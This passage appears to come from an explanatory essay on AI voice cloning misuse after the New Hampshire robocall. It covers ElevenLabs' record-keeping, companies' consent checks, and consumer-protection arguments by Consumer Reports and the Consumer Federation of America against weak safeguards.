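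Within a week of the New Hampshire robocall, Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had banned the account behind it. The company required a credit card for voice cloning, so it should have had a payment record, but it was unclear whether it had given this to the state's investigators. The case supports keeping records more than checking consent, because ElevenLabs had cloned the president's voice without his agreement. However, a careful criminal could use a stolen card and a false name to avoid being identified.

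US consumer law prohibits unfair business practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. When hardly any company checked consent, a cloning service could argue that a check was impractical. That is harder to argue now that OpenAI, Speechify and Google all check consent by comparing the speakers in two recordings. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

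The Consumer Federation of America makes the same argument against Speechify and adds that displaying a script without checking the words is deceptive, because customers will assume that the safeguard works. On that theory, a company that advertises a consent check but doesn't perform it could be liable. The federation also argues that Speechify can't rely on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because Speechify's own software generates the speech.

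These remain arguments in a draft complaint, and a court might reject them. Even a successful case would have little effect on an anonymous person using an open model. Claburn reported in The Register that the person who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment accepted that open-source software complicates matters, but still thought it was worth pressing American companies to do more.
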